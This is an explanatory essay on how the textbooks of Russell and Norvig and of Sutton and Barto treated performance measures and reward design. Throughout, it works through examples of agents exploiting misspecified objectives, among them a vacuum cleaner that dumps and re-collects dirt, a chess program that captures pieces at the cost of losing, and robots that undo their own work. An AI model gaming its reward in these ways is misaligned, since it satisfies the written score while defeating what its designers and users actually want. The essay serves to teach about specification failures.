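# What AI textbooks before 2015 taught about designing performance measures and rewards

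## The two textbooks and the terms they use

The designer of an artificial intelligence system that acts on its own usually has to state its goal as a score, and the score can differ from the intended goal. Chapter 2 of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), "Intelligent Agents", gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it cleans up and therefore brings in more dirt to clean. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) gives the example of a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces and captures them even when that loses the game.

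### The books and their readers

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, who later worked at Google, published their book in 1995 and revised it in 2003, 2010 and 2020. Pearson's page for the fourth edition, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a release date of April 2020 and a copyright year of 2021, so citations may use either year. The book covers the whole field, including search, planning and decisions under uncertainty. Russell and Norvig unify these topics by treating AI as "the science of agent design".

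Universities widely adopted Russell and Norvig's textbook. An old version of Wikipedia's *Artificial Intelligence* article cites a list of 1,178 schools that had adopted it by April 2010. An undated biography of Russell on the website OpenMind gives a figure of over 1,300 universities in 116 countries, and mentions translations into thirteen languages. Another biography, *Stuart Russell*, from the Bennett School at Cambridge, gives a figure of over 1,500 universities in 135 countries. Figures in an author's biography are only a rough guide, but all these sources indicate wide adoption. In 2016 the AAAI, a learned society for AI research, honoured Russell and Norvig for a "definitive textbook" that had "systematized the field".

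Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote a narrower book, *Reinforcement Learning*, about the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error, guided by a number that measures how well it is doing. The first edition, published in 1998, was meant for a one-semester course. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the second edition as about twice as large, and it adds a section on designing reward signals. When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) gave the pair the Turing Award, it described the 1998 book as "still the standard reference in the field" and said it had been cited over 75,000 times.

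Russell and Norvig put their warning in a footnote about a vacuum cleaner, and adoption figures don't show how many lecturers spent time on it. The footnote is in the chapter that introduces the vocabulary for the rest of the book, which suggests that students at least had it in front of them. Sutton and Barto's preface is stronger evidence, because it recommends most of Chapter 3, including the section with the chess program, even for a broader course that uses only part of the 1998 book.

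### An agent and its return

Both books start with the idea of an agent, and one small example can introduce the related terms. A wheeled robot has to find the door of an unfamiliar room and leave. The floor is made up of squares, and the robot moves one square at a time.

Russell and Norvig define an **agent** as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through "effectors", their word for motors, hands and the like. The robot, with its camera and wheels, is an agent. They also call a clock a degenerate agent, because nothing it could perceive would change what it does.

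Sutton and Barto draw a tighter boundary around the agent, which for them is only the part that learns and decides. Anything that part can't change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors and camera. The boundary depends on what the agent can control, not on what it knows, so an agent may know exactly how its score is computed and still be unable to set that score itself.

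A **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. One policy for the robot is to roll forward until it touches a wall, then follow the wall to an opening. Another is to pick a random direction on every square. Sutton and Barto call the policy the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. For them, learning means changing the policy based on experience.

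What drives the change is the **reward**, a single number that the agent receives after each step. Suppose the robot gets 0 for every ordinary step and 1 for the step that takes it through the door, at which point the run ends. Sutton and Barto mention this as a frequent choice for robots in mazes. The reward for one step says very little, because nearly every step earns 0. The agent's task is therefore to make the total over the whole run as large as possible, and this total is the **return**:

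G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the **discount rate**, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If the robot starts three steps from the door and goes straight there, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is

G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

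If it wanders about and needs ten steps, the 1 arrives after nine zeros, and the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The discount rate settles how much the detour costs:

| Discount rate γ | Return, 3 steps to the door | Return, 10 steps to the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 1 the two routes score the same. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so a robot three steps from the door has no reason to prefer one move over another. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". A designer who wants speed without discounting can instead give a reward of −1 for every step in the room, which Sutton and Barto describe as another common approach to mazes. The direct route then has a return of −3 and the detour −10.

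The designer chooses both the rewards and the discount rate, and a careless choice of either can change which behaviour scores best.

Discounting also makes it possible to compare returns in tasks that never end. Without it, a robot that patrols the room forever and earns 1 at each step would collect an infinite total, and so would a robot that earned 1 at every second step, so their totals could not be used to rank them. With γ below 1, both totals are finite. At γ = 0.9, the first robot's return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The second robot, which earns 1 on the first, third and fifth steps and so on, gets 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

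The last basic term is the **value function**, the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each situation. For a robot that walks straight to the door, again with γ = 0.9, the square next to the door has a value of 1, since the next step earns the reward. The three squares behind it have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, in order of distance from the door. Each value is the reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the square it leads to.

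The squares therefore have different values, even though all but the last give the same reward. This is why Sutton and Barto say that an agent should choose actions by value, not by reward. A robot that always moves to the neighboring square with the highest value reaches the door, whereas one that compares immediate rewards finds zeros almost everywhere. Values are harder to obtain than rewards, because the environment supplies rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate values from its own experience and keep correcting them. Values also depend on the policy, so the square three steps from the door is worth much less than 0.81 to a robot that moves at random.

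Sutton and Barto treat rewards as primary, because they define the problem, and values as secondary, because they are only predictions of reward. If a designer gets the rewards wrong, even a perfect value function will predict the wrong quantity.

### Performance measure, utility function and reward

Russell and Norvig's central term in 1995 is the **performance measure**, the standard by which outside observers judge how well an agent has done. They rejected the idea of asking the agent itself because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted something they failed to get.

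In the robot example, the observer might be a person who times how long the robot takes to leave the room. One run is not enough, because a robot that always turns left will do well in a room with the door on the left. Russell and Norvig therefore want the average performance over a class of environments, which here means many rooms with doors in different places.

Their outline of an agent program takes in one percept at a time (whatever the sensors deliver), updates a memory and returns an action. They point out that the performance measure is not part of this program, and that an agent can often do well without any explicit knowledge of it. Their example is the square-root function on a calculator, which they count as a very simple agent. It gives the right answers but contains no statement of what makes an answer right. Similarly, the wall-following robot will find the door every time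 in an empty room without measuring how long it takes.

The simulation code in the chapter keeps the performance measure separate from the agent. On each turn the simulator gives every agent its percept, collects the actions and works out the new state of the world. It then applies the performance measure and adds to a list of scores, which stays in the simulator. The agent receives only percepts. Russell and Norvig warn programmers, who write both the agent and the simulator, never to let the agent look at the simulator's record of the world.

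In Sutton and Barto's scheme, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives states and rewards from it. The reward, like the performance measure, comes from outside the agent, but the agent receives it at every step and learns from it. If a person timing the wall-following robot changes her mind about what counts as a good time, the robot will behave as before, but changing a learning robot's reward will in time change its behaviour.

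The **utility function**, a term that Russell and Norvig took from economics and decision theory, falls between these two. It assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each sequence of states, according to how "happy" that state would make the agent. The robot's utility function might give 10 to being outside, 3 to being in the room with a charged battery and 0 to being in the room with a flat one. An agent with a utility function can predict the result of each possible action and pick the action whose result has the highest number. This helps when a goal alone is too crude, for example when several routes lead to the door but some are safer or use fewer resources than others.

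Exercise 2.1 of the 1995 book is a one-line question about the difference between a performance measure and a utility function. The chapter gives most of the answer. The performance measure belongs to the observer, and the agent may not contain it at all. The utility function expresses the agent's own preferences, and in some designs it is part of the program. The two can disagree. For example, the robot's utility function may count every bump against a chair as a loss, while the observer judges the robot only by how long it takes.

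The chapter does not use these terms entirely consistently. Russell and Norvig define an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it expects to maximise "its performance measure", as though the measure belonged to the agent. They also say that any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, so the term can describe an agent's behaviour as well as name one of its components. The most natural reading is that a designer chooses a utility function in the hope that an agent which maximises it will also score well on the performance measure.

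The utility of a whole sequence of states roughly corresponds to what Sutton and Barto call the return, and the utility of a single state is often closer to what they call a value than to a reward.

### Misspecification and loopholes

Two other terms are useful for describing what can go wrong. **Misspecification** is a gap between the objective written down for an agent and the one the designer has in mind. A **loophole** is a way to score well on the written objective without doing what the designer wanted.

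Suppose a robot's designer wants it out of the room and, to keep the programming simple, gives it a reward of 1 each time its wheels cross the threshold in either direction. The run continues after the first crossing. From three steps away, with γ = 0.9, a robot that leaves and stays outside has a return of 0.81. A robot that reaches the door and then rolls in and out at every step has a return of 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + …, which comes to 8.1, ten times as much. The loophole is rolling back and forth across the threshold, and the misspecification is the difference between counting crossings and wanting the robot outside. Ending the run at the first crossing removes the loophole because the robot can then cross only once, but the reward rule is as inexact as before. Whether a misspecification does harm therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on how the objective is written.

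"Misspecification" and "loophole" are later terms for problems that both textbooks describe. Russell and Norvig wrote that "you often get what you ask for", and Sutton and Barto wrote that it is critical for the rewards to "truly indicate what we want accomplished". Either sentence would serve as a description of misspecification, and each pair of authors followed it with an example of a loophole.

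A wrong reward affects the agent directly because the agent learns from it. If only the observer sees the score, a wrong performance measure has no direct effect on the agent, but it can still do damage through the designer's choices. A designer who builds agents to do well on the measure, or who tries twenty and keeps the one with the best score, will tend to end up with an agent that exploits whatever the measure leaves out. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner illustrates a faulty measure, and Sutton and Barto's chess program illustrates a faulty reward.

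## The vacuum cleaner scored on the dirt it collects

Russell and Norvig's 1995 edition uses a vacuum cleaner to illustrate performance measures. It calls the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift a "plausible" measure for an agent that has to vacuum a dirty floor. It then describes a more sophisticated measure that also takes account of electricity and noise, and jokingly adds a third that gives top marks to a machine that cleans quietly and still finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. The warning about counting dirt appears only in a footnote to the joke.

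The footnote warns people who set performance measures that if they measure success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and get a good score. Russell and Norvig add that these people really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

This last remark explains why a sensible designer might choose the flawed measure. Weighing the dirt takes one reading at the end of the shift, whereas checking the floor means looking at all of it repeatedly. The largest room in the chapter's exercises has 15 by 15 squares, and inspecting every square at each of 1,000 steps would take 225,000 observations. A simulator already has this information, but in a real building somebody has to collect it.

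The more sophisticated measure does not solve the problem. Its penalties for electricity and noise slightly reduce the gain from bringing in dirt, but collecting dirt is still the only way to score points.

Russell and Norvig do warn against one bad measure in the main text. If the observer counted only the dirt cleaned up in the first hour of the day, agents that start fast and then do little would score higher than agents that work steadily. Russell and Norvig therefore want to measure performance over the long run. This improves the timing, but the score is still the amount of dirt cleaned up.

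### The same measure in the exercises

The chapter keeps using dirt collected as a measure after the footnote criticises it. Russell and Norvig illustrate how a simulator keeps score with a measure that totals the dirt cleaned in a shift. Exercise 2.5 then asks students to build a simulator for a vacuum-cleaner world. It gives the goal as "to clean up and go home", but the score rewards dirt collected rather than a clean floor: 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, minus 1 point for each action, and minus 1,000 points if the machine is not at home when it turns itself off.

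The flaw does no harm in this exercise. The machine can only go forward, turn right, turn left, suck up dirt and turn off, so it cannot put dirt down. No new dirt appears during the run, and the walls of the grid keep the machine from reaching dirt elsewhere. The machine that collects the most dirt therefore also leaves the cleanest room.

The scoring works well within these limits. Exercise 2.7 gives each square a 5% chance of containing dirt, so an unvisited square is worth 5 points on average, while a machine next to it loses only 1 or 2 points by moving there. Exploring therefore raises the expected score. Going home does too, since the trip from the far corner of a 15-by-15 room takes 28 moves and a turn or two, which loses far fewer points than the 1,000-point penalty for not returning. The best agent will sweep the room and return, as the designer wanted.

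The chapter includes another measure of this kind, without a footnote about it. In a table of example agents, an interactive English tutor has the goal of maximising the student's score on a test. The score is a proxy for the student's English, much as the weight of the dirt is a proxy for the state of the floor, and a tutor that could pass on the answers could raise the score without improving the student's English. In the same table, the medical diagnosis system has the goal of a healthy patient, which is what the designer wants.

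### What a dump action changes

A small calculation shows how much the score depends on which actions the machine has. The world has two squares, A and B, both dirty, and the machine starts on A. A run lasts 1,000 steps. The machine can move left, move right or suck up one piece of dirt, and it can now also "dump" one piece from inside itself onto the square below.

An ordinary cleaner sucks up the dirt on A, moves to B and sucks up the dirt there. It collects 2 pieces in three steps and nothing after that. A dump-and-suck cleaner stays on A and alternates between sucking up the same piece of dirt and dumping it. In 1,000 steps it collects that piece 500 times.

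No other policy collects more than 500, because after the first two pieces the agent has to dump dirt before every suck. An agent that maximises dirt collected will therefore choose a policy like this one, even though B is never clean and A is clean only half the time.

Suppose the observer instead gives one point for each clean square after each step. The ordinary cleaner gets 1 point after each of the first two steps and 2 after each of the remaining 998, for a total of 1,998. The dump-and-suck cleaner gets 1 point after every suck and 0 after every dump, for a total of 500.

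| Measure | Ordinary cleaner | Dump-and-suck cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of dirt collected | 2 | 500 |
| One point per clean square per step | 1,998 | 500 |
| Exercise 2.5 prices | 193 | 49,000 |

For the last row, A is the machine's home and the machine starts facing B. The ordinary cleaner earns 200 points for two pieces of dirt and uses seven actions: suck, forward, suck, two turns, forward and off. The dump-and-suck cleaner earns 100 points for each suck and loses 2 points for each pair of actions, a net gain of 98 per pair. It never risks the 1,000-point penalty because it never leaves home. If the run had no time limit, it would always score more by continuing than by turning itself off.

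Changing the number of points for each piece of dirt does not fix the measure. Dumping dirt and sucking it up again loses points only if a piece of dirt is worth less than 2 points. At 1.5 points, the pair of actions loses half a point, but so does driving to the next square and cleaning it. A reward low enough to stop the dumping therefore also stops most of the cleaning.

Counting clean squares also rewards cleaning early. A machine that does nothing for 997 steps and cleans both squares in the last three collects 2 pieces of dirt, the same as the ordinary cleaner, but scores only 4 on the clean-square measure.

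### The score in the published code

Russell and Norvig's Lisp programs for the vacuum world score the machine differently from the exercise. The programs are in the online repository *aima-lisp*, which was the book's original code base in 1995, according to its README. A file headed *The Vacuum World* describes the measure in nearly the same words as the exercise, with 100 points for each piece of dirt "vacuumed up", but the line of code below this description counts the pieces of dirt currently inside the machine.

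The difference would matter if the machine could dump dirt it had collected. The simulator, which survives in a copy in the Debian Linux distribution (*basic-env.lisp*, 2002), recalculates each agent's score after every step and overwrites the old one. The pseudocode printed in the 1995 chapter instead passes the old scores to the performance measure, which can then add to them. Under the simulator's code, the machine would lose 100 points by dumping a piece of dirt and regain them by sucking it up again. It would end up 2 points worse off because each step takes away a point, whereas under the exercise's wording it would end up 98 points better off.

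The programmers may not have meant this as a safeguard. As long as the machine can't put dirt down, the number of pieces it holds always equals the number it has vacuumed up, and counting what it holds is simpler to program.

The simulator also ignores any command that is not on the vacuum world's list of actions, which contains suck, forward, turn and shut-off. An agent program that returned "dump" would waste a step. A more general file, *grid-env.lisp*, defines a "release" action for putting down an object in the agent's hand, but the vacuum world leaves it out. Adding it would probably not be enough to allow dumping, because "suck" moves dirt into the machine's body, not its hand.

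This code still lets the machine use the footnote's loophole of bringing dirt in from outside, because the score depends on how many pieces the machine holds and not on where they came from. Suppose a designer opened a door to a dirt heap ten squares from home, straight ahead of the machine. The machine could drive there, suck up 50 pieces, turn round and drive back in 72 steps, for a score of 5,000 − 72 = 4,928. It would not need to drop the dirt on the floor first, as the agent in the footnote does. The only limit is how much the machine can hold. According to a comment in *grid agent*, a University of Washington version of the grid code, the function that stores dirt works only "if there is room".

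The code also differs from the exercise in its penalty for not returning home. The exercise deducts 1,000 points if the machine turns itself off away from home. In any simulator with a time limit, a machine could avoid this penalty by never turning itself off, and this simulator stops after 1,000 steps by default. The code prevents this by deducting the 1,000 points whenever the machine is away from home at the time of scoring.

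Some students met the measure in this form in a 1997 University of Washington course, which used an almost identical copy of *The Vacuum World*. They would have seen a score on every run, because the programmers had removed the option to run an environment without one. A comment in Debian's copy calls that option "silly".

### The passage in later editions

By the 2010 edition, the warning had moved from the footnote into the main text, directly after the proposal to measure the dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift. In this version, the agent repeatedly cleans up the dirt and dumps it all back on the floor, rather than bringing dirt in from outside.

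The 2010 wording is also firmer. In the 1995 footnote, Russell and Norvig wrote that "you often get what you ask for" and attributed the behaviour to "some clever agent". In 2010 they dropped the word "often" and wrote that "what you ask for is what you get" whenever the agent is rational. A rational agent in their sense maximises its expected score, so one that can dump dirt and is scored on dirt collected will dump it. The behaviour now follows from the book's central definition, whereas the footnote could be read as a joke.

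The replacement, used in the calculation above, gives one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Russell and Norvig then state the general rule that it is better to design a performance measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment" than according to how one thinks the agent should behave. Scoring the dirt collected rewards the behavior expected of a vacuum cleaner instead of the clean floor its owner wants. Sutton and Barto give very similar advice about chess, that a reward should express what the designer wants and not how to achieve it.

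On the next page, Russell and Norvig use the new measure in an example with two squares and 1,000 steps. They claim that a simple agent, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, is rational, and they set the proof as an exercise. The only actions are Left, Right and Suck, so a student who programs this example can't reproduce the dumping described on the previous page.

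They also point out that the same agent would do badly if it lost a point for each movement, because it keeps driving back and forth over a clean floor. In the two-square example it would make 998 moves and end with 1,998 − 998 = 1,000 points. An agent that stopped moving after cleaning B would make one move and end with 1,997. The penalty fits the rule if the owner cares about electricity or wear, since those are also effects on the world.

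The 1995 footnote says that floor cleanliness is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. The revised 2010 passage omits this useful point, so its readers learn which measure is better but not why anyone would be tempted by the worse one.

The fourth edition (2020) keeps the dumping example and the rule, according to a reader's chapter notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, but it treats objectives differently elsewhere.

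### Counting events and scoring states

Dirt collected is a count of events, and the number of clean squares describes a state of the world. The two are linked by simple bookkeeping. Each time a square goes from dirty to clean, the number of clean squares rises by one, and each time a square goes from clean to dirty it falls by one. So over any run

cleanings = dirtyings + (clean squares at the end − clean squares at the start).

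In the two-square world the bracket can't be more than 2, so any points beyond 2 must come from squares that got dirty again. The equation is 2 = 0 + 2 for the ordinary cleaner and 500 = 500 + 0 for the dump-and-suck cleaner. Counting cleanings therefore gives the agent a point for every new mess it cleans up, including messes it made itself.

The flaw does not show in Exercise 2.5 because nothing there makes a clean square dirty again. The number of cleanings therefore equals the reduction in dirty squares, and the designer can use either as the measure. The flaw appears when the agent, or anything it can influence, is able to undo a cleaning.

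A designer who can only observe events could subtract a point each time a square gets dirty. The score is then the net improvement, which is 2 for the ordinary cleaner and 0 for the dump-and-suck cleaner. The Lisp code has this effect for dirt that the machine dumps, and the formula for safe shaping, the extra rewards that speed up learning, relies on a similar cancellation. But net improvement doesn't measure speed, so the lazy machine that waits until the last three steps also scores 2.

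An agent may not need a special action to exploit a count of collected dirt. In a later exercise that Russell and Norvig call "Murphy's law", the Suck action fails to clean a dirty square 25% of the time and deposits dirt on a clean square 25% of the time. Suppose a machine stays on square A and sucks at every step. After each suck, the square is dirty with probability 0.25, whatever its state before, and the next suck removes that dirt with probability 0.75. Over 1,000 steps, the machine collects about 188 pieces of dirt, while one that sucks only when it detects dirt collects 2.

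If the observer counts clean squares, the ranking reverses. The machine that always sucks has A clean after 75% of its steps and never cleans B, so it scores about 750. The careful machine needs a few extra attempts and averages 1,997. Russell and Norvig set this exercise to make students think about agent programs, and they don't link it to the warning about dumping. But it shows that removing the dump action is not a reliable fix, since a faulty part can also make dirt.

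Scoring a state helps only if it is the right state. The Lisp code scores the contents of the machine, which still rewards a trip to the dirt heap. Scoring the cleanliness of the floor can also leave a loophole, because a machine able to lock the door could keep the floor clean by keeping everyone out.

The designer must also decide how to add up the states. Russell and Norvig note in 2010 that an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Suppose one machine keeps one of the two squares clean for all 1,000 steps, and another keeps both clean for 500 steps and neither for the other 500. Each scores 1,000. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some have plenty and others are very poor, and they leave the reader to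 decide which is better.

The designer can express a preference by changing how each step is scored. Suppose the designer subtracts the square of the number of dirty squares at each step. The steady machine always has one dirty square, so it loses 1 point per step, or 1,000 in total. The other has two dirty squares for half the run, so it loses 4 points per step in that half, or 2,000 in total, and the steady machine scores better. If the designer instead gives a point only when the whole floor is clean, the steady machine gets 0 and the other gets 500. The second score might well suit a shop that opens for half the day.

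### The can-collecting robot

Sutton and Barto also use a count of events, in the same section as their warning about rewards. For a robot that has to find and collect empty soda cans for recycling, they suggested in 1998 a reward of zero most of the time and +1 for each can "collected (and confirmed as empty)". Without the condition in brackets, the robot would also take full cans off people's desks.

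Sutton and Barto's second edition (2018) gives a reward of +1 for each can collected and drops the bracketed words. This looks more like tidying than a change of mind, because a longer example one page earlier still says that the reward becomes positive when the robot "secures an empty can". But a programmer who copied only the shorter sentence would get a reward further from what the designer wants.

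Neither wording stops the robot from collecting the same can twice. If it could put a can down, it could pick up the same empty can all day and confirm each time that it was empty. It can't do this in the longer example, where the learning agent makes only the high-level choice to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. The cans go into a bin on the robot and stay there, so the robot can't inflate the count this way, for the same reason as in Exercise 2.5.

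Another robot in both editions, an arm that picks up objects and places them, can undo its work. Its reward might be +1 for each object "successfully picked up and placed". The agent controls the motor voltages directly, so as described, the arm could pick up an object it has just placed and place it again. To prevent this, the designer would need a conveyor belt that carries finished objects away, or a sensor that counts only objects from the supply tray.

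The can-collecting robot also shows that the size of a penalty matters, even when the count is safe. In the 2018 version the battery is high or low, and the robot gets −3 whenever it runs flat and someone has to rescue it and recharge it fully. Suppose each search has an even chance of draining the battery by one level, waiting brings in one can, and the discount rate is 0.9. If a search yields four cans on average, the best policy on a low battery is to recharge, with a value of 24.8 against 24.1 for another search. If a search yields ten cans, searching again is better, by 64.25 to 63.68, and the robot goes flat in half of its low-battery searches. The designer has in effect accepted this by making the penalty for a rescue equal to the reward for three cans, but the person who has to fetch the robot may disagree with that penalty.

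A University of Washington course assignment from 1997 comes closer to scoring the state of the office. Its "garbage agent" extends the vacuum world with paper, garbage, recycling bins and garbage cans. The agent earns points for putting things in the right containers and loses points for mistakes, for each step, and for any paper or garbage still lying loose. It therefore loses points if it picks something up and leaves it loose somewhere else.

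## The chess program rewarded for taking pieces

In Section 3.2, "Goals and Rewards", of their 1998 book, Sutton and Barto recommend that a program learning chess or checkers receive a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game. They warn against rewarding subgoals, such as taking the opponent's pieces or gaining control of the centre of the board, because the program might find a way to achieve them without winning. For example, it might take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game".

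Taking pieces normally helps in chess. A player with an extra queen usually wins, so a designer might choose this reward because it would push the program in the right direction in most games. Sutton and Barto object that it rewards a method of winning, when the designer should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

The rule assumes that designers can tell their goals from their methods, which can be hard. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a robot arm that picks up and places objects a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. If the owner wants to protect the motors, smooth motion is part of the goal and the penalty belongs in the reward. But if the owner only believes that smooth arms work faster, the penalty prescribes a method and could make the arm slower than it needs to be.

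### A price for captured pieces

In beginners' chess books, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. Suppose a designer gives the program a reward of c for each point of material it captures, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

One program takes 34 points of material, everything except a single rook, and is then checkmated by that rook, for a return of 34c − 1. Another takes 4 points and wins, for a return of 1 + 4c. The losing program gets the higher return when 34c − 1 > 1 + 4c, which means c is above 1/15, or about 0.067.

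| Reward per point, c | Takes 34 points and loses | Takes 4 points and wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.66 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 1/15 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 33 | 5 |

The last row shows the rewards if a programmer copies the piece values straight from a chess book. The loser receives more than six times as much as the winner.

Subtracting points for the program's own losses doesn't help much. If both programs lose 4 points of their own material, both returns fall by 4c and the threshold stays at 1/15.

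An even smaller c can make a draw worth more than a win. If c is above 1/35, or about 0.029, a program that takes all 39 points and then stalemates the bare king gets 39c, which is more than the 1 + 4c it would get for winning after taking only 4 points.

If c is below 1/39, any win gives a higher total reward than any draw, and any draw a higher one than any loss (as long as no pawn is promoted, which can add to the material on the board). But during a game the program has to choose between moves with different chances of winning, and even a small c can make it choose badly. Take c = 0.02, so that capturing a queen adds 0.18 to the reward. Suppose that taking the queen lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 52%, and that there are no draws. The expected result falls by 0.16, from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 to 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. This is less than the 0.18 gained, so the program takes the queen.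 For any value of c, the program will accept a drop of up to c/2 in its chance of winning for each point of material.

### What discounting adds

Discounting makes the problem worse because captures come before the result. With γ = 0.95 per move, a win forty moves after a capture is worth 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, at the time of the capture. Capturing a queen at c = 0.02 is worth 0.18, more than the win.

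Suppose the program can take a queen now and a rook on its next move, but will then lose forty moves after taking the queen. Its return is 0.18 + 0.095 − 0.13, or about 0.15. If it ignores both pieces and wins after the same forty moves, its return is about 0.13. Losing therefore has a higher return than winning, even though c is below 1/39, the limit that kept finished games in the right order without discounting.

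Discounting can also distort a goal-only reward. With γ = 0.95, a certain win forty moves from now is worth 0.13, while an immediate gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing is worth 0.20, so the program would gamble. Since a chess game always ends, the designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

### How the flaw differs from the vacuum cleaner's

The cleaner that dumps dirt and sucks it up again can keep scoring for as long as it runs, but a chess program eventually runs out of pieces to take. Even if the opponent promotes all eight pawns to queens and the program takes everything except the king, it collects only 103 points.

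The chess reward instead creates a trade-off between taking pieces and winning. Leaving promotions aside, the best possible game is to take all 39 points of material and then win, for a return of 1 + 39c. A program that is much stronger than its opponent can do this, and its only fault will be delaying checkmate to collect the last few pawns. The reward makes it lose games when it has to choose between material and the win, which happens more often against a good opponent. A designer who tests the program only against weak players might therefore never notice the flaw.

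The size of the reward also matters more in chess than in the cleaning example. Reducing the reward for each piece of dirt did not stop the dumping until the reward was so small that the cleaning stopped too. In chess, reducing c from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the chance of winning that the program will give up to take a queen from 45 percentage points to 4.5.

Sutton and Barto's other subgoal, control of the centre, is closer to the vacuum cleaner example if the designer rewards it on every move. Suppose the program gets 0.01 for each move on which it controls the centre. If it wins in 40 moves, it gets at most 1.4, including 1 for the win. If it shuffles its pieces behind a blocked centre and draws after 150 moves, it can get 1.5. The longer it keeps control of the centre, the more it gets, until the rules of chess end the game.

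### Where knowledge of the game belongs

In a footnote to the warning, Sutton and Barto say that the initial policy or the initial value function, or "influences on these", are better places than the reward for a designer's knowledge of chess. For example, a designer could start the program with a policy of taking undefended pieces, or with a value function that gives higher estimates to positions where it is a queen ahead.

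As examples, the 1998 footnote cites Lin (1992), who guided a learner with a teacher's demonstrations; Maclin and Shavlik (1994), who used written advice; and Clouse (1996), who used a trainer that suggests actions. In the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto keep the chess warning almost word for word and still recommend the initial policy and value function, but drop the three citations. A new footnote refers readers to the later section on designing reward signals.

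A small example shows why the place matters. In one position, the program can take a queen, which always leads to a loss by checkmate, or play a move that captures nothing and always wins. The program keeps an estimate of each move's return and normally plays the move with the higher estimate. After the game, it changes the estimate for the move it played to the midpoint between the old estimate and the return it received.

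Suppose first that the program is rewarded only for the result, but the designer has wrongly set its initial estimates to 0.8 for taking the queen and 0 for the quiet move. The program takes the queen, loses, and lowers its estimate for that move from 0.8 to −0.1. In the next game it plays the quiet move, which now has the higher estimate, and wins. This raises the quiet move's estimate to 0.5, so the program has no reason to take the queen again.

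Suppose the designer sets the right initial values, −1 for taking the queen and 1 for the quiet move, but also gives a reward of 0.3 per point captured. Taking the queen now returns 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, while the quiet move still returns 1. The program starts out playing correctly. If it sometimes tries the other move, as a learning program must, its estimate for taking the queen rises to 0.35 after one try and 1.03 after two. From then on it usually takes the queen and loses.

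| Times the program has taken the queen | Estimate with wrong initial value, reward for result only | Estimate with right initial value, extra reward for captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.55 | 1.03 |
| 3 | −0.78 | 1.36 |
| Many | −1 | 1.7 |

The general formula makes the difference clear. If V₀ is the initial estimate, G the return and α the fraction of the gap that the program closes after each game (here 1/2), the estimate after n games is

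Vₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ V₀ + [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] G.

As n grows, the weight on V₀ shrinks toward 0 and the weight on G rises toward 1. The designer's initial guess therefore affects only the early games, while the reward, as part of G, determines where the estimate ends up. More learning corrects a mistake in the initial value but increases the effect of a mistake in the reward.

This holds only under two conditions. First, the program has to try a move to correct its estimate of that move. If the designer had given the quiet move a value of −0.5, and taking the queen led to a draw with an estimate of 0, a program that always picked the higher estimate would draw every game and never discover that the quiet move wins. Second, the program must be able to store the right estimate. Chess has far too many positions to store a separate value for each, so a program has to use a formula or neural network that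 covers them all, and the formula or network may not fit every position.

A program with a goal-only reward can also learn from a capture before the game is over. When it takes a queen, its estimate of the final result rises, and it can then raise its estimates for the positions that led there. Sutton and Barto allow for this when they say that an agent may define internal rewards for itself. If the program goes on to lose, the estimate falls again. A later proof showed that initial values can have the same effect as one kind of extra reward.

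### Backgammon learned from the result

Several researchers built game programs along these lines in the 1990s. None of the experiments described here also trained a program with rewards for captures, so they can't show how much damage such rewards do. They show whether a program can learn to play well from the result of the game, and how much a good starting point helps.

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a neural network trained at IBM to estimate White's chance of winning from a backgammon position. The reward was 1 if White won and 0 if Black won. The network played both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate for the side to play. It was trained by temporal difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. The result of the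 game therefore gradually affects the estimates for earlier positions.

The network began with random weights, and its input described little more than where the pieces stood and whose turn it was. It still reached what Tesauro calls a fairly strong intermediate level, better than conventional commercial programs and better than similar networks trained on a large collection of human expert moves.

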